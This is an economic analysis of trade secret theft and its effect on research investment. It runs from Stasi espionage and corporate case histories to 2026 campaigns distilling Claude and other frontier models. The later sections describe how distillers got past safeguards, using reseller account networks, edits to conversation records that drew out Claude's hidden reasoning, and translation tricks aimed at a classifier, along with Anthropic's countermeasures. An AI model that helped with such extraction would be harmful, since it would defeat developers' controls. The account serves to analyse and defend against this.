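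Glitz and Meyersson estimated that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity across the whole economy would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If the East was 40% as productive as the West, for example, it would otherwise have been about 35% as productive. So twenty years of systematic theft helped East Germany noticeably but left most of the gap in place. The effect was larger in electronics, where in the 2017 version they put the West German lead at 416% in 1989 and estimated that it would have been 562% without espionage.

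A few high-quality stolen items produced most of the benefit, and industries already close to the Western frontier gained the most. These findings suggest that AI developers have more to fear from a capable rival than from one far behind, and that one set of weights or one important training method could be worth more than thousands of routine documents.

East Germany's own research suffered. Glitz and Meyersson found that industries with more stolen information applied for fewer patents, which they used as a measure of ordinary research. The historian Kristie Macrakis had already argued that the programme's secrecy conflicted with the openness that science needs. East Germany reverse-engineered IBM's System/360 computer but struggled to make a one-megabit memory chip. OODA Loop, a technology news site, quotes Meyersson as calling espionage "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for world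 leadership.

This is mildly reassuring for a company whose secrets are at risk, because a thief that neglects its own research has to steal again to stay close, and the victim can sell something newer in the meantime. But East Germany had a planned economy and faced a Western trade embargo. A private company with its own large research budget could use stolen work to save money on old problems and spend it on new ones.

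### What happens to the owner

The Stasi files are much better evidence of the thief's gain than of the victims' loss. Glitz and Meyersson found that the espionage had no effect on productivity growth in the West German industries it targeted. They attribute this to East and West German companies rarely competing for the same customers. Market segmentation protected the victims, meaning that law or geography let the copier sell to some customers and not to others. In terms of the earlier worked model, the thief's share of the victim's profit, s, was close to zero even though the theft was certain.

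This supports the view that widespread copying need not ruin the return on research, but only where something keeps the copier out of the victim's market. It also doesn't show whether spying reduced research spending, because a West German electronics company could have kept improving its productivity while spending less on research than it would have without the spying.

There is little research on how companies respond when their secrets are stolen. Glitz and Meyersson wrote in 2017 that economists had paid industrial espionage little attention, and that to their knowledge nobody had measured its role in technological progress. They cited estimates that it cost the American economy about $19 billion a year and the German economy about €11.8 billion, both from the low end of a wide range. These totals do not show whether a company that loses a secret cuts its next research project, speeds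 it up or carries on unchanged.

A good study of victims would compare their research budgets before and after a theft with those of similar companies that had no theft. This would be hard because thieves choose targets that are doing well, so the victims' budgets would probably have been unusual anyway, and because some companies in the comparison group would be victims without knowing it. Studies of share prices can detect a loss of value within days of the news, but they don't show the company's later research spending.

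Governments have sometimes forced companies to share their inventions. Like theft, this ends a company's exclusivity, but it is easier to study because it isn't secret. The American government sued Bell, the national telephone company, for shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. Under the 1956 settlement, Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

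Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other companies. Free access to Bell's patents produced a lasting increase in inventions that built on them, but only outside telecommunications. Their 2017 working paper puts the overall increase at 17% and attributes it mainly to young and small companies.

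The lack of any increase in telecommunications fits David Teece's account of complementary assets. Bell ran the telephone network and was the main buyer of telephone equipment, which it made itself, so a competitor could now use Bell's patents for free and still have nobody to sell to.

The Bell case shows what copiers gained but is less useful for judging how owners react. Bell's laboratories later produced major inventions, such as the Unix operating system in 1969, which fits F. M. Scherer's earlier finding that compulsory licensing did not discourage research. But Bell's regulated telephone monopoly paid for its research, so Bell could afford to continue after losing exclusive use of its patents. A company that depends on sales of one model has no such income.

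The settlement also required Bell to give free licences only for its existing patents, and Bell had already paid for the research behind them. Losing old inventions should reduce a company's next research budget only if it makes the company expect to lose new ones too, or leaves it short of cash. Similarly, a developer that loses the weights of a $2 billion model to theft has less reason to train another if it concludes that its defences don't work, but it may have no reason to spend less if it finds and fixes the weakness.

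### How far the results apply to AI

The legal changes in these studies were small compared with the theft of a frontier model. As a rough estimate from the earlier worked model, with a theft at month 3 and b at 0.5, a law that removed a risk (p × s) of 0.02 would enlarge the most profitable training run by about 3.2%, the same as the rise Png found in pharmaceuticals. The 10.4% rise that Johnson and colleagues found corresponds to removing a risk of about 0.06, if better protection caused the whole rise.

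Removing a risk of 0.4 would double the size of the run. The modest effects in these studies are therefore what one would expect if the laws made little difference to the risk, and they can't show whether a much greater risk would cause a large response. A company might ignore a small risk but abandon a project when the risk is large, or it might spend more to regain its lead over a close copy, as in the escape-competition effect.

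Frontier developers are also very different from the average company in these samples. Png's data end in 1998 and Johnson and colleagues' in 2014, and most of the firms sold products that lasted for years. AI developers release several generations of models in the two to four years that a response takes to show up in patents. Their budgets also depend heavily on outside investors, who may react to a theft faster than a manufacturer's research managers would.

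Most of the leading American developers are based in California. The state has not enforced non-compete agreements since 1872, according to the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, though 29.3% of firms based there still make every worker sign one. The law blog Written Description (2018) notes that California and many other states also reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine, as the federal act of 2016 allows.

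OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore raised enormous sums in a state where researchers can move to a rival immediately. This is evidence that such investment does not require strong protection against leaks through staff. California's rules may even have helped. Johnson and colleagues mention the legal scholar Ronald Gilson's argument that Silicon Valley overtook the technology companies around Boston because its engineers were free to move. Companies there gain ideas from one another as well as losing them. Johnson and colleagues' main estimates leave out California because no other state was similar enough to compare it with, so they do not show how much difference a stricter rule would make there.

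Foreign theft is a bigger gap in the evidence. A company can sue an engineer who leaves for a local competitor, but a hacker working for a foreign government may never appear in an American court. A stricter state trade secret law therefore hardly changes the risk from foreign hackers, and a company's response to the law reflects only its worries about employees and domestic competitors. If foreign thieves account for most of the expected theft of a frontier model, these studies have measured how companies respond to the smaller part of the risk.

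The finding that job restrictions reduce invention is still useful for deciding how to protect a model. The damage seems to come from keeping people and their ideas in one place. Encrypting a weight file and limiting which computers can open it do not stop a researcher from changing jobs, so a developer can protect its weights without reducing invention in this way. Protecting its methods is more likely to involve restricting what its researchers can learn from each other or where they can work next.

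## Case histories: technology firms robbed by state-linked rivals

Changes in trade secret law alter the risk of theft only slightly, whereas American Superconductor, Nortel, SolarWorld and ASML all suffered actual thefts or break-ins. Their research decisions afterwards are better evidence of how theft affects investment than the losses that prosecutors and newspapers quote, because a company can lose a great deal of money and still keep investing. A company can also cut research for reasons unrelated to theft, and three of the four had other serious problems.

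### American Superconductor and Sinovel

American Superconductor, now called AMSC, sold software and electrical equipment to makers of wind turbines. About 70% of its revenue came from one customer, Sinovel, a Chinese manufacturer partly owned by the state. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, Sinovel recruited Dejan Karabasevic, who ran an engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, and on 7 March 2011 he secretly downloaded source code from a company computer in Wisconsin. The software regulates the flow of electricity from turbines to the grid.

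Sinovel wanted the code for new turbines and for retrofitting old ones. It had agreed to buy more than $800 million of products and services from AMSC, and with the code it could avoid buying many of them. It installed software compiled from the stolen code in several turbines in Massachusetts. The American builders of those turbines later helped the investigation.

AMSC lost almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. The value of outside shareholders' stock fell from $1,391.9 million ($31.10 a share) at the end of September 2010 to $149.2 million ($3.93 a share) a year later, according to American Superconductor's *Form 10-K* (2011) and *Form 10-K* (2012). In 2018 a jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel. The judge put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million and imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in two instalments, the second due in May 2019,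 according to Caixin Global's *Sinovel to Pay More Than $50 Million in Trade-Secrets Case* (2018). AMSC therefore recovered about a tenth of its losses, seven years after they occurred.

The theft did not cause all of this damage. Most of the fall in the share price came before the public knew about the theft. The shares dropped by about 42% on 6 April 2011, after AMSC disclosed that Sinovel was refusing deliveries, and the company announced the theft only in September. AMSC also had to correct its accounts, because it concluded that it should not have booked revenue from shipments to Sinovel in the last three months of 2010, when it could not be reasonably sure of collecting the money. Sinovel was already a doubtful payer before Karabasevic downloaded the code. China's wind industry had also built too many turbines, and Sinovel's sales soon collapsed, so AMSC would probably have lost much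 of this business even without the theft.

Still, the code made it easier for Sinovel to drop its supplier without paying what it owed. A customer that depends on a supplier's software eventually has to pay its debts or stop making turbines.

AMSC's quarterly figures, taken from American Superconductor's *Form 10-Q* for mid-2011 and American Superconductor's later filings, show what happened to its research.

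| Quarter | Revenue | Research and development |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2010 | $97.2m | $7.3m |
| October–December 2010 (corrected) | $31.6m | $8.4m |
| April–June 2011 | $9.1m | $8.1m |
| October–December 2011 | $18.1m | $5.9m |
| April–June 2012 | $28.7m | $3.9m |

In the first full quarter after the theft, AMSC spent more on research than a year earlier, although its revenue had fallen by 91%. A year after that, research spending had halved. The slow decline suggests that AMSC cut research because it was running out of money rather than because it had decided research was no longer worth doing. AMSC also took $102.7 million of charges for unwanted inventory and purchase commitments, according to its annual report, quoted in GuruFocus' *American Superconductor Corp. Reports Operating Results (10-K)* (2012). Research spending kept falling even as revenue began to recover.

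AMSC survived, partly by buying other companies and selling more equipment for electricity grids and ships. It reported revenue of $299.2 million for the year to March 2026 (AMSC, 2026), slightly more than the roughly $287 million in the year of the theft, without adjusting for fifteen years of inflation.

### Nortel

Nortel, a Canadian maker of telephone and internet equipment, was one of the world's most valuable technology companies in 2000. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2012 that hackers apparently based in China had been inside its network since at least 2000. They used passwords stolen from seven senior people, including the chief executive, and took technical papers, research reports, business plans and emails. Nortel discovered the breach in 2004. According to Brian Shields, who led its internal investigation, the company changed the passwords and did little else, and the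 hackers stayed for years.

Nobody has established who used the material, so it is impossible to say which sales, if any, Nortel lost because of the hackers. Many people suspected Huawei, a fast-growing Chinese competitor, but Huawei denied any involvement and no court has linked it to the break-in.

Nortel filed for bankruptcy in January 2009 and soon sold its businesses to other companies. But there are many better explanations for its collapse than theft. Telephone companies stopped buying when the internet bubble burst, and Nortel had paid very high prices for acquisitions. It dismissed its chief executive in 2004 over an accounting scandal and had to correct several years of results. The 2008 financial crisis then ended its remaining hope of raising money. Jonathan Calof and colleagues at the University of Ottawa, who interviewed former executives and customers, blamed an inflexible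 management culture and customers' loss of confidence in the company.

Nortel cut research spending from nearly $4 billion in 2000 to about $2 billion in 2003, while its revenue fell by about two thirds. The cut cannot have been a response to the risk of theft, because Nortel did not discover the hackers until 2004. After the discovery, research spending stayed close to $1.9 billion a year until 2006, so there is no sign that learning of the theft discouraged Nortel from investing. That may only be because its managers did not take the break-in seriously.

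Nortel's patents were still valuable after hackers copied its research, because copying it did not give the hackers the legal right to use it. In 2011 a group that included Apple and Microsoft bought about 6,000 of the patents for $4.5 billion. Patents protect frontier AI developers less, since these developers keep most of their methods secret.

### SolarWorld

SolarWorld, a German solar panel manufacturer with a large factory in Oregon, was leading a campaign in 2012 for American duties on Chinese panels. That year, hackers stole thousands of its files, according to a 2014 American indictment of five Chinese military officers, who never stood trial. The files covered its cash flow, production costs and manufacturing lines, and included confidential advice from its trade lawyers.

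A competitor could have used the financial files to work out how long SolarWorld could survive a price war, and the legal files to prepare for the trade case. SolarWorld later told American trade officials that Chinese companies had also used its stolen research to start making PERC cells, a more efficient design, sooner than they otherwise could have. No court tested that claim. Australian university researchers had published the basic design in the 1980s, so Chinese companies could learn about it lawfully. Stolen production files would have helped most with the harder task of turning the design into a cheap factory process.

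SolarWorld filed for insolvency in 2017, but it would have struggled even without the hacking. It lost about €300 million in 2011, the year before the theft described in the indictment, because Chinese manufacturers with cheap state loans had built far more factories than the market needed and panel prices had collapsed. SolarWorld had also signed long-term contracts to buy silicon at prices that were soon far above the market rate. In 2016 an American court ordered its subsidiary to pay a supplier about $793 million for breaking those contracts.

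SolarWorld continued its research after the hack. It moved PERC cells into mass production, and in early 2016 it announced one that converted about 22% of sunlight into electricity, then a record for the design. It evidently still thought better cells were worth developing, but it might have spent more on research if panels had been more profitable. The market had so much spare capacity that rivals would have driven down the price of an improved panel even if they had invented the improvement themselves instead of stealing it.

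### ASML and XTAL

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print circuits on silicon chips, and is the only supplier of the most advanced type. Its Californian subsidiary makes software that helps chipmakers adjust the patterns they print so that the circuits come out in the intended shape. In 2014 former employees of the subsidiary founded a competitor, XTAL, which had a sister company in Beijing, Dongfang Jingyuan. According to evidence at a later trial, one engineer took about two million lines of the software's source code.

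XTAL used the secrets to develop a competing product and offered it to Samsung, an important ASML customer. ASML sued, and in 2018 a California jury ruled in its favor. XTAL soon went bankrupt, so ASML could collect little of the $845 million awarded in the final judgment in 2019, though it did get XTAL's intellectual property. The state link is weaker here than in the other cases. ASML rejected press reports of a Chinese government conspiracy and described the culprits as employees who had broken the law to enrich themselves.

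The award is a poor measure of the harm. ASML's revenue doubled from €5.9 billion in 2014 to €11.8 billion in 2019. Over the same period its research spending rose from about €1.1 billion to €2.0 billion, and it reached €4.3 billion by 2024. This growth came mainly from demand for chips and from ASML's new machines, so the figures don't prove that the theft was harmless. ASML may have lost some software sales because of the theft before it won in court. But the theft clearly did not make research unattractive to the company as a whole.

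### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best-documented theft of secrets from a frontier developer involved methods and hardware rather than model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, he copied material from internal documents into a notes application, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The government counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

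Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and to make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The designs were therefore valuable, but Google did not necessarily lose that value when they were stolen. Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and promised it could reproduce Google's infrastructure. The Wire China reported from the trial that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone or opened them after uploading them. He did download them to his own laptop in December 2023, when Google was close to catching him.

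In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but kept the others. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss, citing the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting the company going, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

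In September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). That sum may well reflect the cost of dealing with the theft more than any lost sales. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $49.3 billion on research and development in 2024, up from $39.5 billion in 2022. Any effect of the theft on that budget is far too small to see.

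The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage convictions, and on 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, three related entities and a startup programme that had funded Zhisuan, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is also appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

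Google was lucky that the thief was not an established Chinese cloud company with its own chip designers, which could have made much better use of the same files. Even then, Google would have lost few customers in China, because it does not run its cloud service there. The greater danger would have been a cheaper competitor in other countries.

### Why some victims recovered

Unlike ASML's thief, American Superconductor's was also its main customer. If a customer that provides 70% of a company's revenue steals what it used to buy, the company loses that revenue even if the thief never sells a copy to anyone else. If the company had twenty equal customers, the same theft by one of them would take only 5%. In the earlier worked model, the thief's share of the profit, s, can therefore be very high even if the thief wins no new customers.

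A frontier developer would be in a similar position to AMSC if it sold mainly through one large cloud company that could run a copied model on its own servers. Most developers have many more customers than AMSC had, but they often depend on a few suppliers of computing power. A supplier that is also a competitor has the chips to run a stolen model, which an ordinary thief lacks.

Complementary assets also helped protect ASML. A chipmaker that bought XTAL's software would still have needed ASML's machines and its engineers to install and repair them, so ASML could lose the code and keep most of what its customers paid for. SolarWorld had no comparable protection, because a builder can install a Chinese panel in place of a German one. Nortel had long relationships with telephone companies, but these became a disadvantage once customers began to doubt that it would survive to maintain their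 networks.

The effect of releasing the next product quickly is harder to judge from these cases. Google has introduced a new generation of AI chips roughly every year or two, so some of what Ding copied in 2022 must have been out of date by the time of his trial. Software that runs a wind turbine can stay useful for as long as the turbine does, and Sinovel needed only a working version. A model's weights become outdated more like Google's chips than like turbine software.

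Wealth probably matters as much as any of these advantages. Google and ASML could have absorbed a large loss without cutting their research budgets, but AMSC could not. Micron and Motorola Solutions also remained large and profitable after Micron's memory-chip secrets reached the Chinese company Fujian Jinhua and Hytera copied Motorola's radio code. With so few cases, we can't tell which advantage matters most, because the survivors tend to have several at once.

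### The thefts nobody hears about

Famous cases are a misleading sample. Suppose five of every 100 thefts ruin the victim. If all five become public but only ten of the other 95 do, a reader who sees those 15 cases would conclude that a third of thefts are ruinous, when only one in twenty is.

Many companies never learn that they were robbed, and those that do have good reasons to keep quiet, since the news could alarm customers and shareholders. Economists could study the Stasi's thefts only because the log of them survived. Those thefts did no measurable harm to West German productivity growth. Nothing came of Ding's theft commercially, so it would probably be unknown if Google and the government had not caught him.

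Case histories can also understate theft. A company may lose contracts to a competitor with suspiciously similar products and never learn why. A startup whose only idea has leaked may fail to raise money and close without anyone investigating. Prosecutors prefer cases with a clear culprit, so they charge more employees who download files than skilled hackers who leave no trace.

### National estimates

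National totals are supposed to include the thefts that case histories miss. The most quoted American figure comes from the IP Commission, a private group of former officials and business leaders. Its 2017 update put the cost of intellectual property theft at $225 billion to $600 billion a year. The National Bureau of Asian Research repeated the Commission's earlier figure of "over $300 billion" when it supported sanctions against foreign thieves.

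The later range comes mostly from the Commission's assumption that trade secret theft costs between 1% and 3% of American GDP. GDP was about $18 trillion, so that theft would cost $180 billion to $540 billion. The Commission added about $29 billion for counterfeit and pirated goods and $18 billion for pirated software to the low figure, making roughly $225 billion. Trade secrets account for about four fifths of the low estimate and nine tenths of the high one.

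The 1% to 3% estimate came from a 2014 report by CREATe.org, which promotes the protection of intellectual property, and the accounting firm PwC. They looked at national research spending and at estimates for other hidden activities, such as tax evasion, corruption, employee fraud and drug trafficking, and judged that trade secret theft was probably of a similar size. They did not count thefts or sample victims' losses. There is no particular reason to expect the sizes to be similar. The estimates for the other activities are themselves uncertain, and a country with more drug trafficking does not necessarily have more trade secret theft.

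Economists have long doubted totals like these. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined three widely quoted estimates of losses from counterfeiting and piracy and could not trace any of them to an underlying study. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, describes a different weakness in estimates based on surveys, which is that a few very large answers can dominate the total. If 1,000 companies answer a survey and one wrongly reports a loss of $50 million, scaling the results up to 100,000 companies adds $5 billion to the estimated national loss.

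It is also unclear what such a total should measure. The AMSC case involved a contract worth $800 million, a court finding of $550 million and a fall of more than $1 billion in the company's value. These figures partly overlap, because a company's shares lose value when it is expected to lose the profit on a contract. Adding them together would count that profit three times. The victim's loss can also be larger than the nation's, because when a thief takes sales from an American company by charging less, American customers may gain part of what the company loses.

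The top of the Commission's range is also hard to believe because of how much companies spend on research. American businesses carried out about $356 billion of research in 2015, so trade secret theft of $540 billion would have cost them about one and a half times what they spent. That is possible, since a good secret can be worth far more than the research behind it, but business research then grew to nearly $700 billion by 2022. Companies would hardly have spent so much more if they had expected thieves to take most of the return, though they might have spent even more without theft.

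## What frontier developers have done while being copied

American companies kept raising their research budgets despite trade secret theft, and frontier AI developers have done the same on a larger scale. Nearly all the copying these developers have reported is unauthorised distillation. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of it, and its October 2026 share prospectus shows what the company raised and spent during the same months.

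### The campaigns developers have reported

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that 16 million exchanges with Claude had passed through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It traced over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies used resellers, which spread requests over thousands of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

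DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. It also had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Developers can usually get ahead of copiers by releasing something better, but a distiller can start copying the new model the same day. The distiller still needs time to train on the model's answers.

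The numbers were much larger by September. The table uses Anthropic's counts, and the later ones are as listed in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The daily averages are those counts divided by the number of days.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Daily average in the later count |
|---|---|---|---|
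| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | – |

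On an average day in that fortnight of July, DeepSeek collected more than five times as many exchanges as Anthropic had found in DeepSeek's entire earlier campaign. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. In June, Anthropic had told two senators that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports. That figure overlaps with the 151 million, so the two can't be added. Some of the growth may come from better detection, because Anthropic can count only what it detects.

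OpenAI's complaints go back to DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in early 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told members of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities" of American developers, according to Dear Hueman. Google has also argued that distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced abilities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Neither company has given a breakdown as detailed as Anthropic's.

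The American government took the developers' side on 8 September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They inferred this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, and did not measure how much the copied answers improved any model.

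Some of the advisory's details are also careless. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, months before GPT-5 came out in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, though the dates would still be wrong. The agencies also listed gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI lets anyone download that model under a licence that permits almost any use.

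China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound". Chinese regulators had already answered similar complaints in private, at meetings with US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

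American developers also build on other people's work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers basing products on Chinese open models. The owners of those models had chosen to publish them, so this is not the kind of copying Anthropic complains of. A closer parallel is the allegation by a group of authors that Anthropic downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle their lawsuit, or about $3,000 a book according to Fortune (2026).

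### How much the copying helped

If distillation explains most of China's progress, it has cost American developers a lot of profit, because they would have had a much longer lead without it. If it explains little, they would have faced nearly the same competition anyway. An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, listing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

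Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of chips because they can pay for one expensive answer and then train on it repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs, which is roughly what happened to East German industry under the Stasi.

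The most useful sceptical account is Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects in response to Anthropic's February figures. Lambert helps build Olmo, an open model trained partly on other models' output. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens an exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens of example answers used for Olmo 3, and he agreed it could meaningfully improve the later stages of training.

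Lambert still doubted that distillation was a crucial factor, for two reasons. First, adding another model's answers to a training set sometimes makes the student model worse, and finding out which answers help is itself a research problem. Second, in reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts uses most of the computing power, and a rival's answers can't replace them.

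The later figures weaken the part of his argument that rests on quantity, but they don't affect his point about reinforcement learning. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, about ten times his estimate for the other two companies together.

Anthropic has tested how much copiers gain from the part of an answer they want most, the model's full reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. That was 8.6 points higher than a model trained on summaries of the reasoning, which scored 71.8%. The total benefit of distilling Claude is harder to judge without the same model's score before distillation.

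Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 gained more than any other open models from customers' new spending on Vercel's service in July. The security agencies accuse both companies of distilling American models, and say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June and withdrew it for three weeks soon afterwards, so Moonshot could have used its answers only late in training. Copied answers probably helped Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 win customers from the companies whose models were copied, but nobody has shown whether the two models would have been good enough without them.

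### What developers raised and spent over the same months

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it published its prospectus and still had $131 billion. It had spent only about $10 billion of investors' money because customers' payments had covered most of its costs. A fall in sales would reduce its current spending more directly than a loss of investor confidence would, but it will need investors' money to pay for what it has promised to buy.

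In early September, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) put the computing commitments in Anthropic's announcements at just over $180 billion. The prospectus raised the total to at least $542 billion by Forlini's count and roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's, presumably because they included different agreements. Much of the total was new or previously undisclosed. Anthropic's computing bill was also larger in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year, even though the company had seen Alibaba and others copying Claude over the summer.

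The commitments are less binding than they sound. One of the largest is Anthropic's contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total. According to InterCapital, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to less than $4 billion at any one time. If copying became much more damaging, Anthropic could quickly give up some of its computing power.

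OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion (Your AI Reference, 2026), about a month after it complained to the House about DeepSeek. PitchBook (2026) notes that OpenAI filed its own draft prospectus confidentially, so its spending is harder to check than Anthropic's. Google, which also sells chips and cloud services to other developers, announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

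Copying could still have had a large effect on these sums, because demand grew at the same time and could have hidden it. In the earlier worked model, with b at 0.5 and no theft, the most profitable run costs $4.5 billion. If customers become willing to pay twice as much for a model of any given quality, the most profitable run costs four times as much, or $18 billion. A theft risk (p × s) of 0.4 then cuts it to about $8.8 billion. That is still nearly double the original budget, so anyone who looked only at the budget might not guess that it would have been about twice as large without the risk of theft.

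Anthropic's sales have grown even faster than that. Your AI Reference puts its annualised revenue at $47 billion by the middle of 2026, compared with revenue of $10 billion the year before. Rivalry between the leading developers also pushed spending up. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, which needs a lot of computing power.

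The months when growth slowed are more informative. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing by its standards. He blamed several models that customers disliked, concerns about data retention with Fable, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and perhaps the season. He did not mention copying, but he was not trying to measure its effect, and a cheaper Chinese model may have made some customers less patient with a Claude model they disliked. Still, a close reader of the accounts could explain the slowdown without mentioning copying.

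### Keeping more of the model out of sight

Frontier developers have restricted who can use their models and how much users can see, as one might expect if they fear copying. Anthropic refuses commercial customers in China and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and startups, because distillers most often posed as one of these to open accounts. OpenAI does not show customers its models' full reasoning by default. Google's Gemini used to show its full reasoning but stopped, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation was the likely reason.

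Anthropic went further in the autumn of 2026. 许 explains that accounts created after 31 August can no longer edit the record of a conversation with its newest models. Distillers had used such edits to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. A classifier looks for other tricks, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged them for requests that the classifier blocks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that distillers were getting 90% to 99% less data. These are early results from the company that built the defences, and distillers have adapted before.

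Distillers pay for their requests, so the revenue Anthropic gives up by blocking them helps show how much it thinks copying costs it. The company said it had lost meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens this way. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would bring in $10 million. Five trillion would bring in $50 million, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Blocking distillers is therefore consistent with a belief that distillation costs Anthropic somewhat more than the revenue it gave up. It doesn't prove that the company expects to lose billions, and Anthropic had other reasons to act, including a worry that distilled models lack safeguards against misuse.

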